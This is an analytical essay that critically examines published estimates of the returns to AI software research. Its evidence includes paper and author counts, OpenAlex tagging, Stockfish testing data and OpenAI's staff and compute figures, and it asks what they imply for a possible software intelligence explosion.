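The 16k in the numerator is the number of trials still to come by 2036. The 80k in the denominator is the sum of those trials and the 64k that have already failed. Faster growth therefore raises both the number of attempts expected before 2036 and the number that have already failed. However fast the field grows, the formula can't exceed 16/80, or 20 per cent.

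If researchers published 3 per cent more papers each year for the same work, then the workforce grew at about 8.2 per cent a year, and the probability given by the formula falls from 8.1 to 6.7 per cent. In the ratio method, the same correction raises r, in this case by 38 per cent. Inflated paper counts therefore make AGI look closer in the formula's forecast and make a self-sustaining acceleration look less likely in the ratio method. Growth in unpublished research would cause the opposite errors.

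A less obvious weakness is that the two growth rates being compared are measured differently. The 11.4 per cent for AI comes from paper counts, while the 4.3 per cent for the typical field comes from spending divided by wages. There is no reason to expect the errors in these measures to cancel, as they might if both rates came from the same source. The AI Index allows a fairer comparison, because it also reports that AI's share of all peer-reviewed papers tripled over the same 20 years. This implies that the number of papers in all fields grew by about 5.4 per cent a year. With that as the typical rate, the formula gives 7.1 per cent instead of 8.1.

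The paper count for AI also covers only 20 years, but the calculation applies its growth rate to the whole period since 1956. The MIRI figures suggest that growth was faster before 1995 and slower for some time afterwards. Davidson tested the case where growth was lower in the past than in the future, and found that the results change little because the changes in the number of past failures and future trials roughly offset each other. Such growth also cannot continue for long. At 12.9 per cent a year, the field would employ about 360 million researchers by 2100, around 5 per cent of today's world population. After 2036, Davidson's projections return to growth of roughly 4 per cent a year, the rate in the wider economy.

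His final estimate for 2036 was also 8 per cent, with a range of 1 to 18 per cent. He reached it by averaging over several versions of the model, including one in which a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system so far.

That last version also uses the paper count in a second way, which is closer to later work. To compare researchers with computing power, Davidson had to decide how many doublings of computing are equivalent to one doubling of total research effort. He used a finding by OpenAI researchers that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 5.5 doublings of software efficiency. At 11 per cent a year, total research effort doubles roughly once in seven years, so he took one doubling of effort to be equivalent to about 5.5 doublings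 of computing.

This is in effect the ratio method applied to AI software. Dividing the two growth rates without rounding gives an r of about 5.2, far above the threshold of 1. Davidson wanted an exchange rate, and did not present the figure as an estimate of r or draw any conclusion about accelerating progress. He warned that the rate might be too low because researchers also contribute in ways that the efficiency figure misses, such as by designing new kinds of model. A more serious problem with using it as an estimate of r is that the output is progress in image recognition, while the input is papers in all of AI. If research on image recognition grew at 21 per cent a year rather than 11, r would be about 2.8.

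### Ninety-three benchmarks

Davidson's model doesn't need a value for the returns to research, because only AI's growth relative to other fields matters. A year earlier, in his 2020 dissertation, Tamay Besiroglu had tried to estimate those returns for machine learning. He fitted a knowledge production function, which is economists' general term for equations such as the Jones law. He measured output by performance on 93 machine-learning benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare their systems, and derived the input from publications.

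Besiroglu reported a fall in research productivity of between 4 and 26 per cent. These figures make most sense as yearly rates, which Bloom and colleagues also use, because a total fall of 4 per cent would be hard to distinguish from no fall. If productivity falls by 4 per cent a year, effort has to double every 17 years to keep progress constant. If it falls by 26 per cent a year, effort has to double every two years and four months. Growth of 11.4 per cent a year, the figure from the AI Index, would be more than enough at the lower rate but far too little at the higher one.

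He also found a strong crowding effect, called "stepping on toes", which corresponds to a λ well below 1. Earlier results also help researchers produce later ones, an opposing effect that economists call "standing on shoulders".

Earlier results can help researchers even while research productivity falls. In the version of the law that Davidson used, earlier results help whenever φ is above zero, but research productivity rises only if φ is above 1. If φ is 0.5, for example, each researcher adds 41 per cent more to the technology per year after it doubles than before. Keeping the same percentage growth would require adding twice as much, so research productivity still falls by 29 per cent.

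Ninety-three benchmarks with different histories can help to separate λ from β better than the single national series that Erdil and colleagues re-examined, provided that the measure of effort also differs between benchmarks. If many benchmarks share one publication series, they add much less information than you would expect from their number.

A possibly larger disadvantage of benchmark records is that most scores have a ceiling, since no system can classify more than 100 per cent of images correctly. If a team of constant size halves its system's error rate every year, from 40 per cent to 20, 10 and 5, accuracy rises from 60 per cent to 80, 90 and 95, and its growth rate drops from 33 per cent to 12.5 and then 5.6. The team's productivity falls by more than half each year when measured by accuracy, but stays constant when measured by the inverse of the error rate. A decline of 26 per cent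 a year could come entirely from the choice between two such scales.

Using records also makes crowding look stronger. In a hypothetical field with no new ideas, where every paper is an independent attempt of the same average quality, only luck decides which papers set records. The expected number of records is about 5.2 in the first 100 attempts and 5.9 in the first 200, so doubling the number of papers adds less than one record. An analyst who used records as output would wrongly conclude that researchers in this field get in each other's way. The effect is weaker in a real field, where later papers build on earlier ones.

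When a benchmark is nearly solved, researchers tend to move on to a harder one. The record on the old benchmark stops rising while the number of papers in the wider field keeps growing, so measured productivity falls further. Leaving out computing power has the opposite effect. Systems often set records because their developers used more computation to train them, but a paper count doesn't include computation, so the gains appear to come from researchers. If the use of computing was growing, researchers' true productivity fell more steeply than measured.

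Nobody can tell from the benchmarks alone which of these errors is largest, so the range of 4 to 26 per cent is weak evidence about how much harder AI research was getting. Later, at Epoch AI, Besiroglu and his colleagues measured output by software efficiency wherever they could. This measure has no ceiling at 100 per cent, and it separates the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing power.

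## Published authors in four software fields, with computer chess as a check

The 2024 survey by Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho gives new estimates of r, the returns to research, for five kinds of software. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls it the most detailed study so far of the returns to software research. For four fields, Besiroglu and his colleagues measured effort by the number of different people who had published on the subject. For the fifth, computer chess, they used the number of tests that the developers ran per day. None of the five estimates uses a count of papers. Only chess has a detailed record of progress, so it shows how far the cruder methods used for the other four can go wrong.

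### Four fields and their tags

Computer vision software interprets images, and its efficiency here is the inverse of the computation needed to train a system to a given accuracy. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, and it is more efficient when the program needs fewer trials to reach a given score. A SAT solver works out whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once, which engineers need to know when they check a chip design. Linear programming finds the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest way to supply shops from several warehouses.

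The efficiency figures come from earlier studies of each field, and their quality varies. For linear programming, the source reports a ninefold speed-up over 20 years, which is a doubling every 6.31 years. For SAT solvers, the source reports only that better algorithms had at least as much impact as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this with the classic pace of Moore's law to get a doubling every two years. That figure is therefore based on a rule of thumb about chips, and because the source says "at least", it gives a lower bound on the rate of algorithmic progress.

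To measure research input, they looked up each field in OpenAlex, which then labelled papers with tags called "concepts", and counted the unique authors listed on the tagged papers. Vision papers had to have both the "computer vision" and "deep learning" tags (deep learning is the use of neural networks with many layers). The other three fields used one tag each.

| Field | OpenAlex tags | Efficiency doubles every | Period | r by the ratio method | Median r, Bayesian | 90% interval |
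|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | computer vision AND deep learning | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | boolean satisfiability problem | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | linear programming | 6.31 years | 1998–2018 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

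All four medians are above 1, the threshold for accelerating progress. In its summary of the study, Epoch AI describes none of these findings as statistically significant, although the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. The median for linear programming is so close to 1 that the true value has almost an even chance of being below it.

The threshold also fits some of these fields badly, because it applies to how efficiently AI systems run. A program that learns a game from half as many attempts does not necessarily need less compute to run afterwards.

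### One observation per field

Erdil and colleagues fitted a version of the Jones law with four unknown parameters: λ, β, θ and one for random noise. For each field they had only one observation of output, the factor by which efficiency rose between two dates, which is not enough to estimate four parameters with an ordinary statistical fit.

They used Bayesian inference instead, which starts from a "prior", a spread of parameter values that seem possible before looking at the data. It then gives more weight to the values that would have made the observed rise in efficiency likely. The table shows medians and intervals for the reweighted spread, called the "posterior".

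The prior was deliberately wide. Both λ and β had a median of 1 and a 90 per cent interval from 0.078 to 12.7. For their ratio, r, the interval ran from 0.027 to 37.5, so its upper end was 1,400 times its lower end. After a single observation, the upper end of the interval for r in vision was only three times the lower end.

Most of that precision comes from the model. If the Jones law holds and the number of authors is an exact measure of effort, few values of r can explain a given rise in efficiency. If either assumption is wrong, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true value. Researchers with a long series can check a model's predictions against each year's progress, but they can't do this with a single observation. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the intervals understate the real uncertainty.

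The close match between the Bayesian medians and the ratio method is not much reassurance either. The prior needed an assumption about how fast each field was progressing at the start, and Erdil and colleagues centred it on r times the growth rate of authors, the pace the ratio method assumes. For vision, the posterior combined that starting point with one observed growth rate, so it was likely to end up near 1.45. They note that the choice of starting pace had a considerable effect, and that the calculation tends to produce a low r when progress is much slower than the assumed pace.

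One observation also provides very little information about λ and β separately. The median λ is above 1 in all four fields and reaches 2.14 for SAT solvers, with an interval from 0.39 to 11.3. A λ of 2.14 would mean that twice as many SAT researchers make progress more than four times as fast, whereas studies of other fields usually find that researchers get in each other's way. The low end of the interval is consistent with strong crowding of this kind.

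### A 600-fold rise in authors

The study does not list the author counts, but their growth rates can be calculated from the ratios. Since r in the ratio method is gA/gI, the growth rate of the number of authors is gA/r. An efficiency that doubles every nine months has a logarithmic growth rate of 0.924 a year. Dividing this by an r of 1.45 gives 0.637 for the number of authors, which is a rise of 89 per cent a year. The same calculation for the other fields gives the figures below. They are only as exact as the rounded ratios, and the code that Erdil and colleagues published would allow a direct check.

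| Field | Growth in authors per year | Rise in authors over the period | Rise in efficiency over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 89% | almost 600-fold | about 10,000-fold |
| Reinforcement learning | 58% | 6.2-fold | 21-fold |
| SAT solvers | 9% | 5.7-fold | 1,450-fold |
| Linear programming | 8% | 4.3-fold | 9-fold |

The number of people working on computer vision cannot have grown almost 600-fold in ten years. Attendance at the largest AI conferences, one of the substitutes that Davidson collected, grew by 21 per cent a year between 2011 and 2018. If the number of vision authors grew at that rate for the whole decade, it rose 6.7-fold. The rest of the almost 600-fold growth, a factor of 87, would have to come from a rise in the share of vision authors with the deep learning tag. That share can't exceed 100 per cent, so in 2012 it would have been at most one author in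 87.

On these assumptions, new people account for about 30 per cent of the growth (measured in logarithms) and the spread of deep learning within the field for about 70 per cent. The 21 per cent figure for vision is a guess, but any believable figure leads to a similar conclusion.

Whether the spread of deep learning counts as new research effort depends on what the researchers who adopted it did before. Many vision researchers used to write rules by hand for recognising edges and shapes. Most of them stopped after a neural network won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. It seems fair to count their work as new effort because the efficiency record from 2012 to 2022 mostly covers neural networks, which they had not worked on before, even though they already worked in computer vision.

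Other researchers already worked on neural networks and merely started calling the same work deep learning, so counting them as newcomers exaggerates the growth of effort. Suppose the tag picked up only half of the relevant authors in 2012 but all of them in 2022. The true rise would then be about 290-fold, and r would be 1.6 rather than 1.45. Even if the tag missed nine in ten in 2012, r would only reach 2.3. An error in the starting count has a limited effect because the ratio method spreads it over ten years of very fast growth.

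A larger problem may be that the count includes authors who use deep learning without improving it. A hospital team that trains a standard network to find tumours in scans would get both tags, as would agronomists who use one to count fruit, but neither team makes training more efficient. If such users made up a growing share of the authors, effort on efficiency grew more slowly than the count, and r is again too low.

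The main error in the opposite direction comes from computing power. Vision researchers had far more of it in 2022 than in 2012. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that existing estimates of r come from years in which computing power was growing fast. Some improvements, such as the transformer (a type of neural network now used in most language models), give a large advantage only in systems trained with a lot of computation. Part of the progress that the method attributes to researchers may therefore have depended on the increase in computing power, and r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

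### Where to draw the boundary

Erdil and colleagues write that their results are sensitive to the choice of input, and that they had too little data to make that choice on principle. Davidson's earlier figures for image recognition, which implied an r of 5.2, give a way to estimate this sensitivity. Davidson and the 2024 study each have an efficiency record and a measure of effort, and pairing each record with each measure gives four values of r. The periods overlap only partly, so the comparison is approximate.

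| Efficiency record for image recognition | Effort: all AI research, 11% a year | Effort: authors on deep learning in vision, 89% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 44-fold in seven years | 5.2 | 0.85 |
| Doubling every nine months | 8.9 | 1.45 |

Switching between the two measures of effort changes r by a factor of six, and switching between the two efficiency records changes it by a factor of 1.7. One of the four combinations gives an r below the threshold. The interval of 0.82 to 2.42 for vision covers only two of the four combinations, because its calculation takes the author count as given.

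The broad and narrow measures are both defensible. Vision researchers adopted the transformer around 2020, three years after machine translation researchers introduced it. The narrow measure's tag combination excludes most of the people who developed the transformer, along with much of the general work on training neural networks that also benefits vision. The broad measure includes this work, but it adds people in areas such as automated planning whose results were never used in image classifiers. As Chan and colleagues explain, leaving out a neighbouring field does no harm if it grew at the same rate as the field being counted, but here the narrow field grew at six times the rate of the broad one.

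It is also odd that only vision papers had to have two tags. Reinforcement learning shifted to neural networks too, and much of its progress from 2015 to 2019 came from systems that used them. Requiring the deep learning tag there would probably have given faster growth in authors and an r below 1.66. Counting all of computer vision would have raised its r to 4.8, on the guess of 21 per cent growth in authors. The apparent similarity between the two fields' returns in the table of results depends on having treated them differently.

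The tags for the two older fields cover a lot of work that has little to do with faster programs. People have used linear programming since the 1940s to plan production and transport, and many papers on the subject apply it to a new industry. The best solvers come largely from companies that sell them and publish few of their methods. Research on the satisfiability problem includes a good deal of pure theory. If the mix of theory, application and solver-building stayed the same over 20 years, none of this affects r, but nobody has checked whether it did.

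Growing teams may also have raised the author counts. *Thirty-Two Years of IEEE VIS* (2022), a study of a data visualisation conference, found that the average number of authors per paper had clearly trended upward. If the same happened in these four fields, only some of the added names represent extra work.

### How OpenAlex assigned the tags

OpenAlex classified these papers as deep learning automatically, using a program trained on labels from Microsoft Academic Graph, an earlier database that Microsoft closed at the end of 2021. The concepts formed a tree with six levels and about 65,000 entries, from broad ones such as "computer science" down to narrow specialities.

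The result depends heavily on the program. Scheidsteger and Haunschild (2022), in *Comparison of metadata with relevance for bibliometrics*, compared the labels that the Microsoft database and OpenAlex gave to the same 197 million documents. OpenAlex kept 77 per cent of Microsoft's broadest labels, including 88 per cent of those for computer science but only 24 per cent of those for engineering. Many documents moved from engineering and mathematics into computer science. They warn that such changes might alter the conclusions of earlier studies, and say that narrower labels, such as "deep learning", still need checking.

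OpenAlex also assigned labels much more liberally. About 65,000 documents in the Microsoft database had two or more of the broadest labels, compared with 53 million in OpenAlex. Because the vision count includes only papers that have both of two labels, it rises when a program assigns more labels per paper, even if researchers are writing about the same things.

Like other errors, tagging errors bias r only if they change over time. The error rate is plausibly stable for SAT solvers and linear programming, whose vocabulary has hardly changed in decades, but much less plausibly for deep learning, a term few vision researchers used before 2012.

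OpenAlex no longer maintains the concepts. In April 2024, a few weeks before the study came out, OpenAlex's Jason Portenoy announced in *Upcoming metadata and schema changes* that the service would remove them from its records of authors and institutions. OpenAlex's *Concepts (deprecated)* says that the list of concepts is frozen and that the yearly counts are no longer recalculated. Individual papers still carry concept tags, but OpenAlex does not update or support them. Researchers can therefore roughly reproduce the 2024 counts, but to extend them to later years they would have to rely on unmaintained tags.

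The replacement is a system of about 4,500 "topics", based on which papers cite each other. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, notes that each paper gets one main topic, which makes it harder to find papers by subject. For instance, an article on the regulation of animal cruelty in China is not classified under law. *Constraint-Driven Small Language Models Based on Agent and OpenAlex Knowledge Graph* (2025) adds that the topics cannot represent combinations of concepts within a paper. The vision count used such a combination.

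The new tags also contain many errors. *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall* (2024) quotes test results in which the program's first choice of topic is right 53 per cent of the time on average, and 72 per cent when it has complete information about the paper. Complete records are probably more common for recent papers. If so, accuracy rises over time, which would bias a growth rate. Using concepts up to 2023 and topics afterwards would also create a break in the series unrelated to any change in research.

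### Stockfish

Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers have improved in public for more than a decade. Developers propose small code changes, and a shared testing platform called Fishtest runs trial games to check whether each change makes the program stronger. This process leaves an unusually complete record of the program's development. Erdil and colleagues had 255 observations of progress and used the daily number of completed tests to measure effort.

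They first had to convert playing strength into efficiency. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and the Stockfish project has data on how many points its program gains from extra thinking time. On the advice of one of the project's main contributors, they treated a gain of 143 points as an increase of one in the natural logarithm of efficiency, so a gain of 99 points counts as a doubling. If a new version is 198 points stronger than an old one, it can play as well as the old one with a quarter of the computation.

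On this scale, efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent. The ratio method gives an r of about 2.4 (0.55/0.23), which would put chess far above the threshold.

Erdil and colleagues then fitted the Jones law to the whole series by maximum likelihood, the method they had used on the American productivity data. Their model allowed for sudden jumps, because efficiency leapt in 2020 when the developers introduced a small neural network to evaluate positions. The best fit had a λ of 0.392 and a β of 0.476, which gives an r of 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. At that value, efficiency keeps growing at the same rate only if the number of tests rises 2.3-fold with each doubling of efficiency, compared with a rise of a third under the ratio method's estimate.

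The two results are on opposite sides of the threshold of 1. The fitted value is below it by little more than one standard error, which is not enough to rule out acceleration. Epoch AI calls this value weak evidence against an explosion, but gives it more weight than the four results from author counts because its data are much better.

The test count also passed the check that the American productivity data had failed, with a p-value of 0.004 against 0.13, partly because tests and efficiency did not rise in step. As a second check, Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80 per cent of the observations and used it to predict the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the model with the tests as under the model without them. They chose the 80 per cent cut-off so that the jump of 2020 fell in the first part, and they call the advantage slight.

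The ratio method went wrong because chess was far from steady growth. The growth rate of efficiency changes at a proportional rate of λgI − βgA a year. With the fitted exponents and average growth rates, this is 0.392 × 0.23 − 0.476 × 0.55, or −0.17, so the growth rate was falling by roughly 16 per cent a year. The project began with many easy improvements, and dividing two averages attributes to the testers gains that came from starting early.

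None of this can be used to check author counts. A test is closer to an experiment than to a person, and the number of tests depends on how much computing power volunteers lend to the project as well as on how many ideas the developers have. The number of tests may also drift as a measure, since a test in 2023 may represent more computation than one in 2013. As a program gets stronger, the remaining improvements tend to be smaller, and it takes more games to distinguish a small improvement from luck.

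### When effort follows progress

Even the Stockfish result depends on the assumption that effort drives progress and not the reverse. Chess programmers can work on whatever interests them, and a project that is improving quickly is more fun than one that has stalled. The neural network of 2020 gave developers a new component to tune. If they ran more tests in response, the discovery raised both effort and progress, and the fit would attribute too much of the progress to the extra tests, making the estimate of λ too high. But developers may also run more tests when improvements become scarce, to find the few that remain. Busy periods would then coincide with slow progress, and the estimate would be too low.

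Erdil and colleagues do not know which effect is stronger and did not correct for either. Economists usually handle this kind of problem with an "instrument", something that changes the amount of effort but affects progress in no other way. For example, if a donor lent Fishtest thousands of processors for reasons unrelated to chess, the speed of progress in the following months would show what extra tests achieve. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument with enough data and found none.

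The same problem is probably much worse in computer vision. The success of neural networks in 2012 is the most obvious reason so many people published on them afterwards. In an extreme case, a constant group of a few hundred people would have produced all the gains in efficiency, and everybody else would have joined because the field was thriving. The ratio method would still give 1.45, but that figure would only measure how strongly success attracts authors. Because a constant group would have kept up steady exponential progress, β would be zero and there would be no limit to the true r.

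That case is unrealistic, since the newcomers clearly produced some of the important ideas. Still, we cannot distinguish it from the case where every author contributed equally using a single observation of vision progress. Yearly data would help a little by showing whether the number of authors rose before or after efficiency did.

### What chess implies for the other fields

How large an error should we expect in fields where only the ratio is available? For effort that grows exponentially, solving the Jones law gives an exact answer:

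ratio ÷ r = 1 + ln(D + (1 − D) x^(−λ)) / (λ ln x)

Here x is the factor by which effort rose over the period. D compares the field's pace at the start with its sustainable pace, which is the pace it would settle at if effort kept growing at the same rate. If D is 1, the logarithm is zero and the ratio method is exact. If the field started faster than its sustainable pace, the ratio is too high. The error shrinks as λ ln x increases, so the ratio method is most accurate when effort rose a great deal and progress responds strongly to it.

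The method failed in chess because λ was small. If λ was also 0.392 in the other fields, and each started at either twice or half its sustainable pace, the true r would be as follows.

| Field | Ratio method | r if the field started at twice its sustainable pace | r if it started at half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.15 | 1.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| SAT solvers | 4.17 | 2.6 | 7.1 |
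| Linear programming | 1.51 | 0.92 | 2.6 |

Nobody has measured λ for authors in these fields, and it may be higher than for chess tests, which would make the errors smaller. But a fast start by a factor of two is modest, since the fitted exponents give a gap several times larger in chess. SAT solvers remain well above the threshold in either case, linear programming can fall on either side, and reinforcement learning comes close to it.

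The starting pace affects vision least of the four fields, and hardly matters there, because vision's author count rose so much. That rise is also the main reason vision has the narrowest Bayesian interval, but it is the number in the study that is hardest to believe as a measure of effort. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the study's evidence as imperfect and mixed, and for vision the imperfection is mostly in the input.

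The Bayesian method should in principle handle uneven growth better than the ratio does, and Erdil and colleagues recommend it over the ratio for fields with little data. They could test it on chess by keeping only the first and last observations and checking whether the resulting interval still contains 0.825. It might not, because the Bayesian medians in the four fields are 1 to 29 per cent below the ratios, whereas the fitted value in chess was about 66 per cent below.

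## Language models measured by papers and by OpenAI's staff and computing

None of the programs in the 2024 study was a language model, although AI companies now use language models to automate their research. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in an exchange with the forum user deep (*All of deep's Comments + Replies*), called the study pretty good but regretted that it left out language models. He wanted Epoch AI to estimate the returns for them directly, using public data and figures requested from companies.

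Anson Ho, who had worked on the 2024 study, and Parker Whitfill of MIT made a first attempt to estimate r, the returns to research, for language models. Epoch AI published their article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in its newsletter on 14 November 2025. They measured research input in two ways, by the number of papers and by OpenAI's staff and computing. Their estimate of r was well above the threshold of 1 using paper counts and slightly below it using OpenAI's figures.

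### Papers as the input

Ho and Whitfill counted the papers that OpenAlex labels with both "natural language processing" and "deep learning". They did the same for computer vision and reinforcement learning, using the tags from the 2024 study. They had a single average rate of software progress for each field, so they also reused that study's Bayesian method with its wide priors.

For language models the median r was 1.89, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For vision it was 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists both results in a table of published estimates. Chan and colleagues give a range of 1.2 to 1.9 across language models, vision and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is probably the lowest, at about 1.2, since the vision figure would round to 1.3.

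The interval for language models lies entirely above 1, but like those in the 2024 study, it understates the uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill don't trust the separate values of λ and β, because earlier estimates of λ were above 1, which is unrealistically high. They blame the lack of data and hope that the ratio of λ to β is still reasonably accurate.

They count papers because more productive researchers publish more, so a paper count gives those researchers more weight. This weighting helps if prolific authors also do more to make software efficient, which is plausible but hard to check. The weighting changes r only if the mix of prolific and occasional authors shifts over time.

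Ho and Whitfill describe this as the approach of previous work, but Erdil and colleagues described their input as the number of unique authors. Since Ho took part in both studies, the difference may just be loose wording, and the published code should show what each study counted. But the results for vision suggest that something changed, because the median fell from 1.44 to 1.26, and both ends of the interval fell by a similar proportion, even though the tags and the method are the same. If the efficiency record is also the same, the newer input grew about 14 per cent faster, at 0.73 a year instead of 0.64.

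Growing teams cannot explain that, because larger teams make the number of authors rise faster than the number of papers. Either vision researchers each began publishing many more papers, or OpenAlex's labels changed between the two studies.

Ho and Whitfill use papers to represent all research input, including the computing power used for experiments. If the typical paper came to need more computing over time, their estimate of r is too high. They concede that papers are a poor measure, partly because a count of publications doesn't directly capture the many people in AI research who train models.

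Dividing software growth by r gives a rough estimate of how fast the number of papers grew. Ho and Whitfill put software growth in language models at about 1.1 a year, so a model needs a third of the training computation that an equally good model needed a year earlier. With an r of 1.89, the number of papers grew by about 0.58 a year, or 79 per cent.

### OpenAI's staff and computing

For the other estimate, Ho and Whitfill write research input as F(L, K), where L is the labour of researchers and K is experiment compute, the computing power for testing ideas. They assume that software has improved at a steady rate, so that the ratio method applies:

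r = gA / (ε gK + (1 − ε) gL)

The denominator is a weighted average of the growth rates of computing and labour. The weight on computing, ε (epsilon), is the percentage by which research input rises when computing rises by 1 per cent and labour stays the same. Labour gets the remaining weight, on the assumption that doubling both computing and labour doubles research input.

They filled in the formula with figures for the period after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI's staff grew by about 0.85 a year (a factor of 2.3), and its spending on computing by about 1.3 (a factor of 3.7). With a weight of 0.67 on computing, the sum is

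0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

and r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. The software growth rate is the one for language models in general, so the whole gap between 0.96 and the 1.89 from papers comes from the input. OpenAI's staff and computing grew about twice as fast as the papers did.

The weight of 0.67 comes from OpenAI's budget. Like Cunningham and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill use each input's share of spending as its weight. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing, so computing's share was 59 per cent. In a second calculation, Ho and Whitfill used a broader definition of research and development, counted only research staff, and included the stock staff receive as pay. This raised computing's share to about 75 per cent, and they used the average of the two figures as the weight.

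The choice of weight hardly affects r, because the two growth rates are fairly close. Several other figures affect r more, and small changes to them move it across the threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, in November 2026 OpenAI's spending on computing was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Elsewhere in their post, Ho and Whitfill say that AI companies almost double their staff each year, which is slower than the 2.3-fold growth in their formula.

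| Change to one figure | r |
|---|---|
| None | 0.96 |
| Weight on computing of 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Weight on computing of 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Spending on computing grows threefold a year | 1.08 |
| Spending on computing grows fourfold a year | 0.91 |
| Staff doubles each year | 1.00 |
| A dollar buys 30 per cent more computing each year | 0.83 |

The last row is hypothetical, but it reflects a real problem. K should be the amount of computing, but the 1.3 is growth in *spending* on computing. Chips get cheaper for the same performance, so the amount of computing grew faster than spending, and the true r is lower.

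The figure of 0.96 assumes steady progress, and would instead be too low if progress has sped up. Ho and Whitfill think the evidence for steady progress is quite weak, and that progress may have sped up with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises an analysis in which these models were as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

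Tadepalli reuses the staff figure but omits experiment compute, because his model covers only the thinking that people and AI systems do. He also measures output mainly by efficiency in running AI systems, whereas the 1.1 is for efficiency in training them. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge the difference. Their argument holds exactly for running efficiency, but for training efficiency only if the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to training computation.

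Tadepalli uses the prices of openly available models to estimate running efficiency, and his main estimate is growth of 1.17 a year. He combines this with three estimates from training to get 0.92, then divides by staff growth of 0.86 to get an r of 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Dividing 0.92 by Ho and Whitfill's input growth of 1.15 instead would give an r of 0.80.

He also calculated how much each of his figures contributes to the uncertainty about an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of it and the growth of research input for 11 per cent. Input growth contributes only that much even though his range for it, 0.64 to 1.15 a year, is nearly as wide as the gap between Ho and Whitfill's two measures. This is a reason to worry about the numerator of r at least as much as the denominator. But the range doesn't allow for research outside the companies,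 which might have grown much more slowly than any company's staff.

Later papers have mostly used the results from paper counts. The range Chan and colleagues quote and the table Tadepalli compiled both omit the value of 0.96 that OpenAI's figures imply, so either one makes this analysis seem to support acceleration more clearly than it does.

### When the stock of computing is fixed

Even an r above 1 may not be enough, because in a software intelligence explosion labour (L) rises while computing (K) does not. How much the lack of extra computing slows progress depends on how well labour can replace it.

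Ho and Whitfill take as their baseline the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics:

F(L, K) = K^ε L^(1 − ε)

With this formula, more of one input always helps, but less and less. If ε is two thirds and computing is fixed, twice as many researchers raise research input by only 26 per cent, and doubling the input takes eight times as many researchers. Once AI systems do all the research, L grows in proportion to software efficiency A, so research input grows as A^(1 − ε). Putting this into the Jones law gives

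(1/A)(dA/dt) ∝ A^(λ(1 − ε) − β)

The growth rate now rises only if (1 − ε)r is above 1. If ε is two thirds, r must be above 3 instead of 1.

| Field and input | r | 90% interval | One third of r | One third of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 0.63 | 0.36 to 1.07 |
| Computer vision, papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 0.42 | 0.24 to 0.70 |
| Language models, OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.96 | – | 0.32 | – |

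After the correction, all the central estimates are well below 1, and only the very top of the interval for language models reaches 1. The weight ε affects the corrected estimates much more than it affected r itself. For OpenAI's figures, a weight of 0.59 gives a corrected estimate of 0.40, and a weight of 0.75 gives 0.23.

Multiplying by one third is the right correction for papers only if the number of papers tracks labour and computing together. If it tracks labour alone, the denominator must also include the growth of computing. With labour growing at 0.58 and computing at OpenAI's rate of 1.3, total input grew at about 1.06, r is 1.04, and the corrected value is 0.35. The advantage of papers over company data then almost disappears.

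The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. Cobb-Douglas is a middle case, with an elasticity of 1. If the elasticity were 0.5, and labour and computing started equal in amount and weight, an unlimited number of researchers on fixed computing could only double the research input, and no value of r would produce an explosion. If the elasticity is above 1, research input eventually grows in proportion to the number of researchers, so computing is not a bottleneck in the long run and the threshold returns to 1.

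Whitfill and Cheryl Wu had tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that computing and labour can replace each other fairly easily if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of any size. But if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, the two are strong complements, so extra labour adds little without extra computing. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear which assumption is right. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the largest scale, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small systems, and more research might improve those extrapolations.

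OpenAI's figures are hard to reconcile with Cobb-Douglas. The formula implies that a company that spends its money well always devotes the same share of it to computing. But if computing spending grows by a factor of 3.7 a year and staff by 2.3, computing's share rises from 59 per cent in 2024 to 69 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in 2026, unless average pay rises by more than half each year. A rising share would suggest that computing and staff can replace each other more easily than Cobb-Douglas allows, and so that the bottleneck is weaker. It would be only weak evidence, because the growth figure covers all of OpenAI's computing, much of which serves customers. Ho and Whitfill call their weight a single snapshot that may change over time.

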